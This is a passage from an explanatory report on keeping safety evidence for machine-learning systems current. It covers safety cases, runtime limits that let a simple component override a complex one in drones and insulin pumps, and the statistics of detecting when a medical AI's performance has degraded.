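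A well-founded number may also be too weak to help. In one of Adelard's examples, a self-driving car's automated system disengaged 110 times in 1.4 million miles. The consultants suggest that a company might claim from this record, with 95% confidence, that the car would have at most 89 crashes per million miles. Conventional cars in the United States have about two, so the claim, even if true, does not show that the car is safe enough. Numbers are most useful in a safety case where somebody can count the events, such as abnormal images among those that radiologists re-read. For judging whether a list of hazards is complete, a statement of who searched for hazards, how they searched and what they might have missed would be more informative than a percentage.

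The hardest objection to answer is that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce harm. Sivakumar and colleagues found that researchers who propose methods for machine-learning systems often do not test them empirically and seldom publish a complete safety case, so others cannot easily check or compare their work. Supporters sometimes point to offshore oil and gas, where Britain began to require safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The industry's safety record later improved, but companies also changed their equipment, training and management after the disaster, so nobody can say with much confidence how much the safety cases contributed.

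The evidence that safety cases help is weak, but that does not show that they fail, and few of the alternatives have been through a proper trial either. Researchers could test at least part of the idea fairly cheaply. Half of a group of hospitals using the same X-ray software could track accuracy alone, while the other half also tracked the assumptions in the safety case. Researchers could then introduce realistic changes into a copy of the system that does not affect patients, such as images from a different detector or a new group of surgical patients, and compare how quickly each half notices and how many false alarms it has to investigate.

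## The case for safety limits enforced during operation

To keep a safety case current, people must gather new evidence about the most complicated part of a system whenever it or its surroundings change. Engineers who favour runtime assurance doubt that anyone will ever gather this evidence fast enough. They would base most of the safety argument on a simple component that overrides the complicated one when the system nears a safety limit. The simple component seldom changes and engineers can test it thoroughly, so evidence about it should stay valid much longer.

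According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the design, called Simplex, to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrade their software while those systems were running. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the design to work in 1998 and quote the computer scientist Lui Sha's later summary, "using simplicity to control complexity".

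### How a simple component guards a complex one

Aviation has a voluntary standard for this design, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269. Its drafters mainly had drones in mind. Suppose a neural network flies a delivery drone that must stay away from houses. Under F3269, the drone would need five parts:

- **Complex function.** The neural network flies the drone. Nobody has shown that it meets normal aviation standards.
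- **Input manager.** This checks data before the trusted parts use them. If the reported position jumps 500 metres in a second, it marks the reading as invalid.
- **Safety monitor.** This compares the drone's position and speed with the limits.
- **Switch.** This passes on commands from either the network or the fallback, never both.
- **Recovery function.** This is the fallback, a basic autopilot that brakes and hovers.

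The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. If detection and switching take a second, the drone covers another 20 metres, so the monitor must act at least 70 metres from the boundary. At 30 metres per second, that distance is about 143 metres. F3269 therefore separates the trigger threshold, where the fallback takes over, from the outer bounds. If the drone crosses the outer bounds, the whole safety system has failed, regardless of what the network did.

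Too much caution makes the drone useless. If engineers set the trigger at 200 metres, the network has no room to fly in a permitted strip 400 metres wide. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says more generally that the practical value of Simplex depends on how conservatively engineers estimate the conditions from which the fallback can recover.

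The designer must also work out the system's coverage, which is F3269's term for the conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some fallback can deal with it. If the fallback can keep the drone hovering in winds up to 40 kilometres an hour, but the monitor's satellite positioning fails between tall buildings, the drone has coverage only in those winds and away from tall buildings. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, say that the designer must close any gap in coverage with a new monitor or fallback, or bar the drone from operating in those conditions.

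In return, ASTM expects that a maker can upgrade the complex function after certification with little new approval. The drone's maker could retrain its network every month and keep the evidence about the braking autopilot. That evidence takes a lot of work to produce, because the trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. ASTM also warns designers not to use the method to make up for a poor complex function.

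The evidence about the simple parts can also become invalid. If heavier parcels reduce the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 87 metres to stop and will overshoot by 17 metres if braking is triggered at 70. But a technician can check the few assumptions behind this evidence with a scale and a test flight, whereas nobody can list all the assumptions behind a neural network's behaviour.

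The complex function can even be a person. One of the standard's examples is a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The pilot is licensed but may be disoriented or unconscious. The system doesn't need to detect either condition, because it only has to compare the aircraft's path with the terrain.

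### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin pumps that adjust their own doses are probably the best medical example of safety limits enforced during operation. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures their glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can make a patient lose consciousness or die, and several hours with too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

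Control-IQ, a controller sold by the US company Tandem, limits these risks in three ways:

- **Dose limits.** It gives at most one automatic correction dose an hour, and only 60% of the amount it calculates. If the pump has delivered half of the patient's estimated daily insulin within two hours, it briefly suspends delivery.
- **Sensor checks.** It stops adjusting doses after about 20 minutes without glucose readings.
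- **Return to a basic mode.** The pump then delivers insulin at the background rate that the patient has programmed, as older pumps do all the time.

This is weaker than the separation in F3269, because the same company designs the controller and its limits. But the limits are simple enough to test exhaustively, and they apply regardless of the dose the controller calculates.

Sue Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ for six months in a randomised trial of 168 people, published in 2019. The share of time users' glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis after the tubing set that carries insulin into the body failed, a fault that a limit on the dose cannot correct.

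Results in ordinary use were similar. In 2021, Marc Breton and Boris Kovatchev, who helped to develop the algorithm, reported that time in range rose from about 64% to 74% among 9,010 people who had used it for a year. Neither study shows how many overdoses the limits prevented, because nobody ran the controller without them.

An earlier system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, shows what happens when the fallback takes over too often. It left automatic mode for several reasons, including spending four hours at its maximum dose. In the trial before its approval, 124 users spent a median of 87% of the time in automatic mode, and none had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis. Cari Berget and colleagues later followed 92 children and young adults in ordinary care, whose time in automatic mode fell from 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth. About 30% stopped using the mode. The two groups differed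 in age, and users also disliked the frequent sensor calibrations, so the exits were only part of the reason for the lower use. Still, patients got much less benefit from the controller than the trial would suggest.

### When one fault defeats both parts

The case for a separate monitor rests largely on multiplication. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a controller issues unsafe commands at a rate of 0.001 an hour and that the monitor misses 1% of them. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the causes of the controller's errors, unsafe commands get through at

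> 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 an hour

or once every 100,000 hours. To show this for the controller alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 hours of operation without an unsafe command. With a monitor, they could run the controller for about 3,000 hours and feed the monitor about 300 unsafe commands, and see no failure in either test. After an update to the controller, they would repeat only the 3,000 hours, provided the monitor still catches the new version's errors.

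Now suppose that 10% of the unsafe commands have a cause that also blinds the monitor. All of those get through, along with 1% of the rest:

> 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.000109 an hour

The rate is then about 0.00011, roughly eleven times the earlier figure. A better monitor would hardly help, because even if it caught every one of the other unsafe commands, the rate would still be 0.0001. Reducing the shared causes from 10% to 1% would cut it to about 0.00002. A maker with a limited budget should therefore usually buy a separate sensor before a better monitor that relies on the existing sensor.

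An insulin system often has only one glucose sensor. If the sensor reads too high, the controller gives too much insulin, and a monitor that uses the same sensor to detect low glucose raises no alarm. A cap on total insulin still works, because it does not depend on the reading. If the sensor reads too low, the controller gives too little insulin, and the cap does not protect against that. In November 2025 the sensor maker Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors could read falsely low, and said that 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths might be connected with the fault.

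*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, because copies of the same design tend to fail together. An experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It used a neural network trained to find the runway in pictures taken during landing. With heavy noise added to the pictures, the network was wrong on 82% of them. A monitor that used the network's internal signals stopped only about 6% of those errors, compared with 20% of errors on the original pictures, apparently because the noise had disrupted those signals. A separate check on basic properties of the picture, such as brightness, stopped every error, but only because it rejected every picture.

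### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

For a drone near a boundary, the monitor can compare the drone's distance from the boundary with a set limit. When the danger is that a neural network will misinterpret an image, engineers often settle for checking whether the network is working in conditions similar to those it was tested in. Dario and colleagues compared three such checks.

One check tests whether the system is inside its operating domain. In the experiment, the aircraft had to be within three nautical miles of the runway and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side, among other conditions, all of which its instruments could measure. More than a third of the ready-made training pictures broke these conditions, so the researchers removed them. A second check compares each picture's brightness, colour saturation and detail with those of the training pictures to look for unfamiliar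 inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution data. A third check looks for unusual signals inside the network.

The table gives the results on 2,212 pictures without added noise, scaled to 1,000.

| Checks in use | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Unfamiliar picture | 41 | 161 | 150 |
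| Network's internal signals | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together the checks stopped about half of the errors, but they rejected 408 of every 1,000 pictures to do it. Rejecting the same number at random would have stopped about 82 of the roughly 200 errors. The network was still wrong on 18% of the pictures that the checks accepted, compared with 20% of pictures without them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks reject too much for use in safety-critical systems. They used a small network and deliberately simple checks, so better checks may do well enough. An aircraft also takes many pictures as it descends and can do without some of them, though if haze spoils one picture it will probably spoil the next.

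Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have similar trouble with medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 of them on microscope slides, surgical video and brain scans. The hard cases were images that resembled the training data but differed in an important way, such as by showing a different type of cancer. A common method treats an image as unfamiliar when the model has low confidence in its answer. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted about 92% of these unfamiliar ones. The second-best method accepted about half.

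Low confidence is an unreliable sign of error because models can be most confident when they are wrong. One model trained to name surgical instruments had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled a familiar instrument a "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to unfamiliar robotic instruments.

The best detector accepted only 12% of the hard cases, but it seemed to rely on differences in how the images were made. It separated slides almost perfectly when both the scanner and the cell type had changed, but did much worse when only the cell type had. In a hospital, such a detector might flag a new scanner but miss a new disease. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that the methods that did best on everyday photographs were often not the best on medical images, so a maker cannot choose a detector from published rankings based on everyday photographs.

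Researchers have reported much better results on chest X-rays, but for easier tasks. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* describes a detector that recognised X-rays taken from the side with 97.5% accuracy. The detector in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* caught all 400 X-rays of bones outside the chest. Both detectors would help catch clerical mistakes. X-rays taken after a chest operation would be a fairer test, because they look much like other chest X-rays.

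### A missed tumour breaches no limit

Runtime assurance suits hazards that engineers can state as physical limits, such as a distance from houses, a dose per hour or a force on tissue. The main hazard of the chest X-ray software is that it reports a scan as normal when the patient has a tumour. A simple monitor cannot distinguish that report from a correct one because both have the same form. To find the error, the monitor would have to detect the tumour itself, which is the neural network's task.

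In the terms of F3269, the X-ray software has an excellent fallback and almost no monitor. The hospital can send any image to a radiologist, usually with some delay, but it lacks a trustworthy way to choose which images to send. A second AI model could read every cleared image and might well find some of the misses. But it would be as complex as the first, so the maker would need the same kind of evidence about it. If both models had learned from similar images, they might also overlook the same faint nodules.

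Complex monitors can also become less reliable when the system they check changes. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, simulated a robot arm placing a cube in a tray and had an AI model judge from a picture whether it had succeeded. Training raised the arm's success rate from 67% to 97%. The judge did not change, but it went from missing 31% to missing 50% of the failures in which the arm was still holding the cube above the tray's floor. In these failures, the trained arm more often held the cube below the tray's rim, which hid the gap from the camera. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 such failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with it above.

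The robot was still safer overall after the update. It failed much less often, so undetected failures of this kind fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the update also invalidated the evidence about the judge. This is evidence against assuming that a maker can upgrade the complex function and leave the monitor unchanged. It also supports using simple monitors, since a sensor in the gripper would have detected a held cube at any height.

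### When stopping is dangerous

A drone can usually hover or land, but many medical devices have no harmless way to stop. Agler places self-adjusting ventilators and anaesthesia machines on the FDA's spectrum of autonomy. A ventilator whose controller can no longer be trusted still has to keep the patient breathing, perhaps at settings that a nurse chose hours earlier, which may be wrong if the patient's lungs have since got worse. A surgical robot halfway through cutting a blood vessel may do more damage by stopping than by continuing.

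False alarms therefore cause harm too. In the earlier example with independent failures, unsafe commands get through at a rate of 0.00001 an hour. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every 10 hours, and one in 1,000 switches to the fallback harms the patient, false alarms cause harm at a rate of 0.0001 an hour, ten times the rate at which unsafe commands get through. These numbers are also illustrative. A maker that reports how many dangerous commands its monitor catches should also report how often the monitor intervenes needlessly.

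A system can avoid unnecessary stops by looking for another safe way to continue. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a method for software that changes its own settings. Before deployment, engineers build mathematical models of the system and of the software that will adapt it, check the adapting software, and write an assurance case with gaps for facts they cannot yet know. After deployment, whenever something changes, the adapting software calculates which settings would still meet the requirements, switches to the best of them, and fills the gaps in the assurance case with the new results.

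The researchers tried ENTRUST on an underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travelled and use no more than 120 joules to do so. In simulation, they made the sensors slow down and recover. Each time, the software switched sensors and changed the vehicle's speed, and the vehicle met both requirements. With its original settings, it would have taken only 7 to 15 measurements per 10 metres during the faults. If the software could not find acceptable settings within two seconds, it had to stop the vehicle.

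Their other test system traded foreign currency through outside web services, which the researchers made slower or less reliable. It could choose among 64 combinations of services, and its fallback was to place no trade. Both systems finished their checks in under two seconds.

The time needed for the checks grows exponentially with the number of choices. The trading system chose between two providers for each of six services. With five providers for each service, there would be 15,625 combinations, and checking them at 30 milliseconds each would take almost eight minutes. Calinescu and colleagues thought their version was suitable for up to hundreds of combinations and expected faster methods to raise that limit. They had not tested their version in real use. ENTRUST also assumes the requirements are correct. If the required 20 measurements were too few to find a mine, the software would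 keep producing valid arguments for an inadequate search.

Later researchers have built on the idea, but most of this work has not reached everyday use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that combined safety monitors with a dynamic assurance case. *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) proposed that when a system detects an unknown hazard, it should react at once and also start a redesign. In 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still described full verification of realistic learning systems as out of reach, and recommended limiting what the learning part may do.

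### What the limits leave to monitor

Supporters of runtime assurance can accept most of these objections and still argue that limits reduce how much evidence a maker has to keep current. The maker of an insulin pump with a reliable dose cap still has to monitor whether the sensors are accurate and the tubing is sound, but does not have to show after every update that the controller will never order ten times the right dose.

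The X-ray software can use limits in the same way. A few lines of conventional code could refuse images from unlisted detectors, images of children, and images of patients who had chest surgery in the past 30 days. In the earlier example of the surgical ward, the surgery rule would have sent all 400 post-operative X-rays to a radiologist, including the 12 complications that the software cleared. The hospital would need to check that its surgery records are complete instead of measuring the software's accuracy on these patients, which is harder. The rule could still miss patients who had surgery elsewhere.

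Even with limits on its behaviour, the software would still miss 22 abnormal images in every 1,000 among its ordinary patients, and doctors would still stop ordering CT scans for some smokers. The limits therefore can't replace measuring what happens to these patients, which the hospital still has to do.

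## How much data it takes to detect that evidence has expired

A hospital that monitors patient outcomes may still find out too late that its safety evidence has expired. Supporters of agreed change plans expect monitoring to reveal a bad update reasonably soon, but engineers who favour runtime limits doubt it. Calculating how much data it takes to detect a bad update can settle much of this disagreement.

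### The rule of three

If a system has handled *n* independent cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of handling *n* cases without a failure. That chance is about 5% when *p* equals 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is higher.

Suppose the chest X-ray software finds all 300 collapsed lungs in a test. The strongest claim the rule supports is that the software misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs. If only 60 of those patients were over 80, the limit for that age group is 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule in the same way for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. If the software misses one collapsed lung, its maker needs 473 cases to support the same 1% limit, and if it misses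 two, the maker needs 628.

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A bigger fleet would finish sooner, but strictly, the miles count only for the version of the software that drove them. A company that released a new version every month would need about 15,000 such cars to finish before the next release, unless it could justify carrying over some of the evidence from earlier versions.

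In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Peter Bishop (2016), of the consultancy Adelard, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. By his reading of RAND's graph, the distance needed would then be about 1 million miles, because crashes are far more common. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent deaths in driverless cars. In a reply with the same title, Thomas (2016) added that the cars would have to meet the same conditions as human drivers, equally often. A million miles on dry suburban roads is weak evidence of how safely a car drives in snow.

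### Detecting a doubling in missed findings

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a failure rate. Detecting a change in that rate takes more data, because some failures are expected even without a change.

Suppose the X-ray software issues 200 "normal" reports a day for a group of hospitals, and 0.5% of them contain an important miss. (Given the accuracy in the pooled studies, that is roughly the error rate to expect where 18% of X-rays are abnormal.) Radiologists re-read 10 of the 200. Then a new detector doubles the miss rate to 1%. The hospitals want at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of raising one if the rate has doubled. The number of re-readings they need is approximately

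> n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ is the new one. The square roots measure how much individual results vary by chance at each rate. The factor 1.645 sets the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.842 sets the 80% chance of detection. The denominator is the square of the change in miss rate, so small changes take a lot of data to detect.

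Detecting a doubled miss rate takes about 1,600 re-readings, or 160 days. Radiologists would expect to find 8 misses among them if the rate had not changed and 16 if it had doubled, and the hospitals would raise the alarm at 13. Because misses come in whole numbers, the true chance of a false alarm is nearer 6%. Meanwhile, the software makes one extra important miss a day, so about 160 extra patients get a wrong "normal" report before the alarm, and the audit finds only about eight of them.

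The table varies the size of the change and the number of daily audits.

| Change in miss rate | Audits needed | 10 audits a day | 20 audits a day | 50 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 0.75% | 5,700 | 570 days, 285 extra misses | 285 days, 143 extra misses | 114 days, 57 extra misses |
| 0.5% to 1% | 1,600 | 160 days, 160 extra misses | 80 days, 80 extra misses | 32 days, 32 extra misses |
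| 0.5% to 2% | 240 | 24 days, 72 extra misses | 12 days, 36 extra misses | 5 days, 14 extra misses |

The smallest change harms the fewest patients each day, but it goes undetected for so much longer that it harms the most patients in total.

For rare errors, a simpler formula gives the number of extra misses that auditors have to see before they can recognise a change. If the error has become *R* times as common, it is about

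> (1.645 + 0.842 × √R)² / (R − 1)

For a doubling of the error rate, this comes to eight extra misses among the cases that somebody checks. The original error rate does not appear in the formula, so the number is eight whether the error used to happen once in 200 cases or once in a million. The number of extra misses among all patients is eight divided by the share of cases checked, which is 160 if that share is 5%.

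Pooling audits from ten similar hospital groups would therefore cut the delay from 160 days to 16 if the fault affected all of them, but about 160 patients would still get a wrong report, because ten times as many patients would be getting reports each day. Only auditing a larger share of the reports would reduce that number. For driving deaths the share is already 100%, since every death comes to light, but there would still be about eight more deaths than expected before the authorities could show that the risk had doubled.

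By the same calculation, the smaller hospital described earlier, with 20,000 chest X-rays a year, would need about 4,300 re-readings to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the software's sensitivity from 97.8% to 95%. That would take almost three months even if radiologists re-read everything the software cleared, so counting misses could not reliably detect this fall within a month.

All these figures hold only if the auditing radiologist is always right. If radiologists find only 80% of the important misses, the audit takes about 2,000 re-readings instead of 1,600.

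### Keeping a running score

In a test with a fixed number of audits, the hospital has to wait until all the audits are complete before it checks the results. If it instead checks every week and raises an alarm the first time the results look significant, each check is another opportunity for a false alarm, and the overall chance of one rises far above 5%.

The usual remedy is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factories in 1954. After each audited report, the hospital updates a score:

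> new score = max(0, old score + w)

The step *w* is ln(p₁/p₀) if the radiologist finds a miss and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if the report was right. Each step measures how much better the result fits the doubled miss rate than the old one. With p₀ = 0.5% and p₁ = 1%, a miss adds 0.693 and a correct report subtracts 0.005, so it takes about 138 correct reports to cancel one miss. The score can't go below zero. Otherwise, two good years would build up a large negative score, which misses from a new fault would have to cancel before they could trigger an alarm.

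The hospital raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold, and the choice of threshold is a trade between false alarms and delay. These are approximate averages for 10 audits a day, counting from a score of zero:

| Threshold | Misses needed, if close together | Time between false alarms | Delay after the miss rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4 | 1.2 years | 74 days |
| 2.8 | 5 | 2.9 years | 107 days |
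| 3.5 | 6 | 6.4 years | 142 days |

If the hospitals instead ran the 1,600-audit test repeatedly, false alarms would be about as rare as in the last row, but the average delay would be about 190 days, since the change would usually begin partway through a test. CUSUM therefore shortens the delay by about a quarter at no extra cost. That is worthwhile, but the delay is still several months.

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues at the FDA tested CUSUM charts for medical AI and reported much shorter delays. They simulated a performance score that fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and normally varied by about 0.05 from day to day. With a sensitive setting, the chart took an average of 26.5 days to detect the fall and gave a false alarm every 404 days on average. With a less sensitive setting, false alarms were 8,197 days apart, but detection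 took 184 days.

They also ran a prize-winning cancer detector on real mammograms, 100 examinations a day, and then began to smooth the images with a filter, as a clinic might do without telling the AI's maker. The detector's specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, and the charts detected the change in three to nine days. Specificity is measured on healthy patients, and there were 100 of them every day. The researchers chose it because the data contained too few cancers to track. So the experiment shows that a hospital can quickly detect a change in false alarms, but it doesn't show the same for missed cancers, which are harder to track.

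*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same scientists, tracked the share of mammograms that the AI called negative, a measure that requires no diagnoses. A change of 1.5 times the normal variation took about five days to detect, with 293 days between false alarms. For the X-ray software, the equivalent is the number of images it clears each day. Tracking that number would reveal a detector that made the software clear half the worklist by mistake, but not a doubling of important misses, which would raise the count only from 200 images a day to about 201.

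Hospitals can calculate thresholds with *AIM-CU*, a free tool from this line of research. It uses the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept to set the thresholds, and it estimates the resulting delay in detection. A maker could include the false-alarm rate and the delay in its monitoring plan, so that a regulator could see what the plan can detect.

### Subgroups and many charts

A fault often affects only some patients. Suppose the miss rate doubles only for the tenth of patients X-rayed on one old machine. They account for 20 of the 200 daily reports and, on average, one of the 10 daily audits. Detecting the change among them would take 1,600 days, more than four years. In the combined figures, the miss rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.55%, and detecting that would take about 127,000 audits, or 35 years.

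The hospitals could take half of their daily audits from the old machine, which would cut the 1,600 days to 320. That works if they already suspect the machine, but it leaves fewer audits for everyone else. If they test ten subgroups separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. To bring that down to 5%, they would need a stricter test for each subgroup, which would raise the number of audits needed per subgroup from 1,600 to about 2,800.

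*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), by a team from the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco, compared several ways of monitoring software that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In their simulations, monitoring predefined subgroups helped when the fault affected one of them, but much of the advantage could disappear when nobody had correctly defined the affected group. The method that most consistently detected changes checked whether the software was overconfident about any of the groups, by comparing its predicted risks with actual outcomes. Its drawback for detecting expired evidence is that an alarm may mean either that the software has got worse or that its predictions for some small group were never accurate.

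Monitoring one product can take many charts, and each chart adds to the chance of a false alarm. In a trial run at two NHS trusts, described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) monitored two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images. They used a platform from Newton's Tree, a company that employs some of them. For every finding that a product could report, they kept one CUSUM chart to detect a doubling in the odds of a positive result and another to detect a halving. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study, so a product that reports ten findings would need twenty charts and produce about one false alarm on average. The researchers saw only a few signals, so the products were probably fairly stable, but a hospital would have had to investigate each signal.

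They also set a minimum of 400 images for each subgroup, such as inpatients or people over 60. That is enough to estimate a common result to within five percentage points. By the rule of three, 400 images without an important miss would still be compatible with a miss rate of 0.75%, which is higher than the 0.5% in the example above. (They had to leave one trust out of most of the results because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days. A monitoring plan has to cover storage too.)

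### Late, missing and altered outcomes

The calculations so far assume that somebody learns the right answer soon after each report. A second reader can supply it the same day, but only for what a radiologist can see on the image. For a tumour too faint for either reader, the answer comes from a later scan or a cancer registry. If that takes six months, the delay adds to the time the chart needs, so detection takes nearly 290 days instead of 107.

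Hospitals often never learn whether the software read an X-ray correctly, and the cases they don't learn about are not a random sample, because patients whose X-rays are flagged get further tests while those who are cleared mostly go home. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. Suppose the software flags 978 of 1,000 abnormal images, and the hospital later learns of only a tenth of the 22 misses. Sensitivity will appear to be 99.8%, when it is really 97.8%. If the true figure then falls to 95%, the apparent figure falls only to 99.5%. A hospital relying on its own follow-up records would probably mistake that drop for noise.

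Second readers avoid this bias if they re-read a random sample, but their reading may change as well. In the FAMOS study, radiographers and radiologists accepted or rejected the software's results in ten sessions over three months. Their rate of agreement with the software held steady at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues take the rise as a possible sign of automation bias, a growing habit of trusting the machine, but the readers may have learned that the software was usually right. Either way, rising agreement in an audit would look like a fall in the miss rate and could hide a real rise. Mixing in some images with known abnormalities would show whether the auditors still find them.

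Predictive software poses another problem for monitoring because doctors act on its predictions. If a program warns of septic shock and antibiotics prevent it, the record shows a warning but no shock, so effective treatment makes the program look less accurate. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, showed that monitoring only the patients who got no extra treatment can work under certain assumptions, for instance that doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts. It works badly when doctors trust the program too much and a fault in the program mainly affects high-risk patients. Nearly all of those patients are treated and therefore excluded from the data, and in the simulations monitoring detected the fault much later.

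Feng's team also tried the method on a program that predicts nausea after anaesthesia, using real records of 2,434 operations at UCSF. They locked the program, began monitoring in December 2019 and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, which is high. The chart began to climb in May 2020 and reached the alarm threshold late that year. Patients feel sick within a day or so of an operation, so waiting for outcomes can account for hardly any of that time. The alarm didn't identify the cause. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health.

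In simulations, retraining the program during monitoring delayed alarms further, by 80 patients at the median after a large change. After a small change, retraining often lowered the alarm rate from more than half to less than half, because the retrained program had already corrected itself. A missing alarm can therefore mean that the problem has been corrected, but only if the program is allowed to change.

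Choosing some patients' treatment at random can avoid distorted outcomes. In the simulations of hospital readmissions, this sped up detection when the fault concerned patients who received a follow-up appointment and slowed it when the fault concerned those who did not. The chart that did not correct for the distortion was the least predictable option, giving the fastest alarm in some settings and one of the slowest in others.

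### When the inputs mislead

Since correct answers are slow and expensive, it is tempting to watch the inputs instead. (Some changes don't even need a chart. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend that the staff responsible subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, since hospitals announce some changes in advance. This is probably the cheapest monitor anyone has proposed.)

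But a change in the inputs may do no harm. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) trained a program to predict income from California census data, then applied it elsewhere. The data from Washington, DC, and from South Dakota differed from California's by a similar amount, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A monitor that tracked only the inputs would have treated the two places alike. Errors can also rise when the inputs stay the same, as when doctors change the definition of a nodule that needs follow-up. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that changes in data and declines in performance need separate statistical tests. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools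 registered with the FDA had a surveillance plan.

Cao's solution is to let the inputs decide when to check answers, and to raise an alarm only on the answers. The reason lies in a formula for the delay. If a monitor decides which cases to check only from the results of earlier checks, its worst-case average delay, counted in cases, is at least roughly

> ln(A)/h + 1/b

The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even if somebody checks every case. *A* is larger when the monitor must give fewer false alarms, and *h* is the amount of evidence in each answer, which grows as the error rate rises further above the permitted limit. The second term is the wait for the next check, where *b* is the share of cases normally checked. If that share is 1 in 500, a fault that begins just after one check goes unexamined for 499 cases. A change in the inputs can end the wait early.

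In tests on two census tasks, the best monitor without access to the inputs took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect harmful changes as a monitor that used the inputs to trigger checks. The gap was widest when the fewest checks were allowed. The input-triggered monitor did poorly when errors rose but the inputs did not change. In that situation, with the smallest budget for checks on one task, it failed to raise an alarm within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs. A combined version, which also made some checks regardless of the inputs, failed in 49 of the 500.

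With an input trigger, radiologists would start re-reading every image the X-ray software cleared as soon as the images began to look different. They would reach 1,600 re-readings in 8 days instead of 160 days, and would correct the misses as they went. If the change in the images proved harmless, the hospitals would have paid for eight days of unnecessary reading. In Cao's tests, harmless changes triggered requests for nearly every answer, and the monitor's design set no limit on them, so a hospital would need a rule for when to stop.

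### Adding operating data to what is already known

When operating data accumulate this slowly, it makes sense to combine them with other evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) accepts that road testing alone cannot show extremely low failure rates, and proposes conservative Bayesian inference, the approach that Littlewood and colleagues applied to software updates.

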